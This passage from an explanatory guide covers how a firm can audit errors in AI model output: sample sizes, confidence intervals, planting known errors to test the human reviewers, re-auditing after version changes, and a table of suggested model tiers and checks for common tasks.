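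If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* claims is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 claims is about 5%. So if the employee finds no errors in 300, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With no errors found, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

When the sample contains errors, the estimated error rate is more uncertain than many people expect. Six errors in 200 claims is a rate of 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.4% to 6.4%. A firm that tolerates at most 2% could not tell from this sample whether the output met its standard.

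Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If 10 of the 865 claims that passed are false, a random sample of 60 will contain none of them about half the time. A sample of 300 will miss them all only about 1% of the time, but checking it takes ten hours.

These calculations assume that the employee recognizes every error. If the employee misses one in five, finding no errors in a sample of 300 only shows that the error rate is below about 1.25%. The firm can estimate the share missed by planting a few false claims in the sample and counting how many the employee finds. It should also draw claims from many different leases, because all the errors may come from one client's unusual contracts.

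An audit applies only to the model, prompt and type of document tested, so the firm should repeat it after any change. A change of version is easy to miss because the default name for Jev in its developer's software points to whichever version is current. Do Rosario and Atef specified an exact version so that the model would not change during their study. A newer version can be worse, as when false citations jumped from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1.

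The table gives a suggested starting point for common tasks. A firm should adjust it based on its own audit results and include the employee's time in the cost per correct result.

| Task | Suitable tier | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting or routing messages | Cheapest | Random sample, repeated after any change of model |
| Extracting a date, name or amount from one document | Cheapest | Quotation match, a person for mismatches and blanks, and a random sample of the rest |
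| Summarizing a document for internal use | Cheapest or middle | Verifier on each claim, and a person who compares some summaries with the full text to find omissions |
| Questions that span many documents | Middle or top, or the cheapest on one document at a time | Quotation match for each document, with ordinary software for counts and totals |
| Code that uses public packages | Cheapest or middle | Registry lookup before installation, and tests written from the original requirements |
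| Obscure facts without a source document | Top, preferably with retrieval | A person looks up every fact that the firm will use |
| Research with citations | Top, with search | A person opens every cited source and reads the relevant part |
| Court filings and medical decisions | Top, for drafts only | A qualified person checks every citation, quotation and factual statement |
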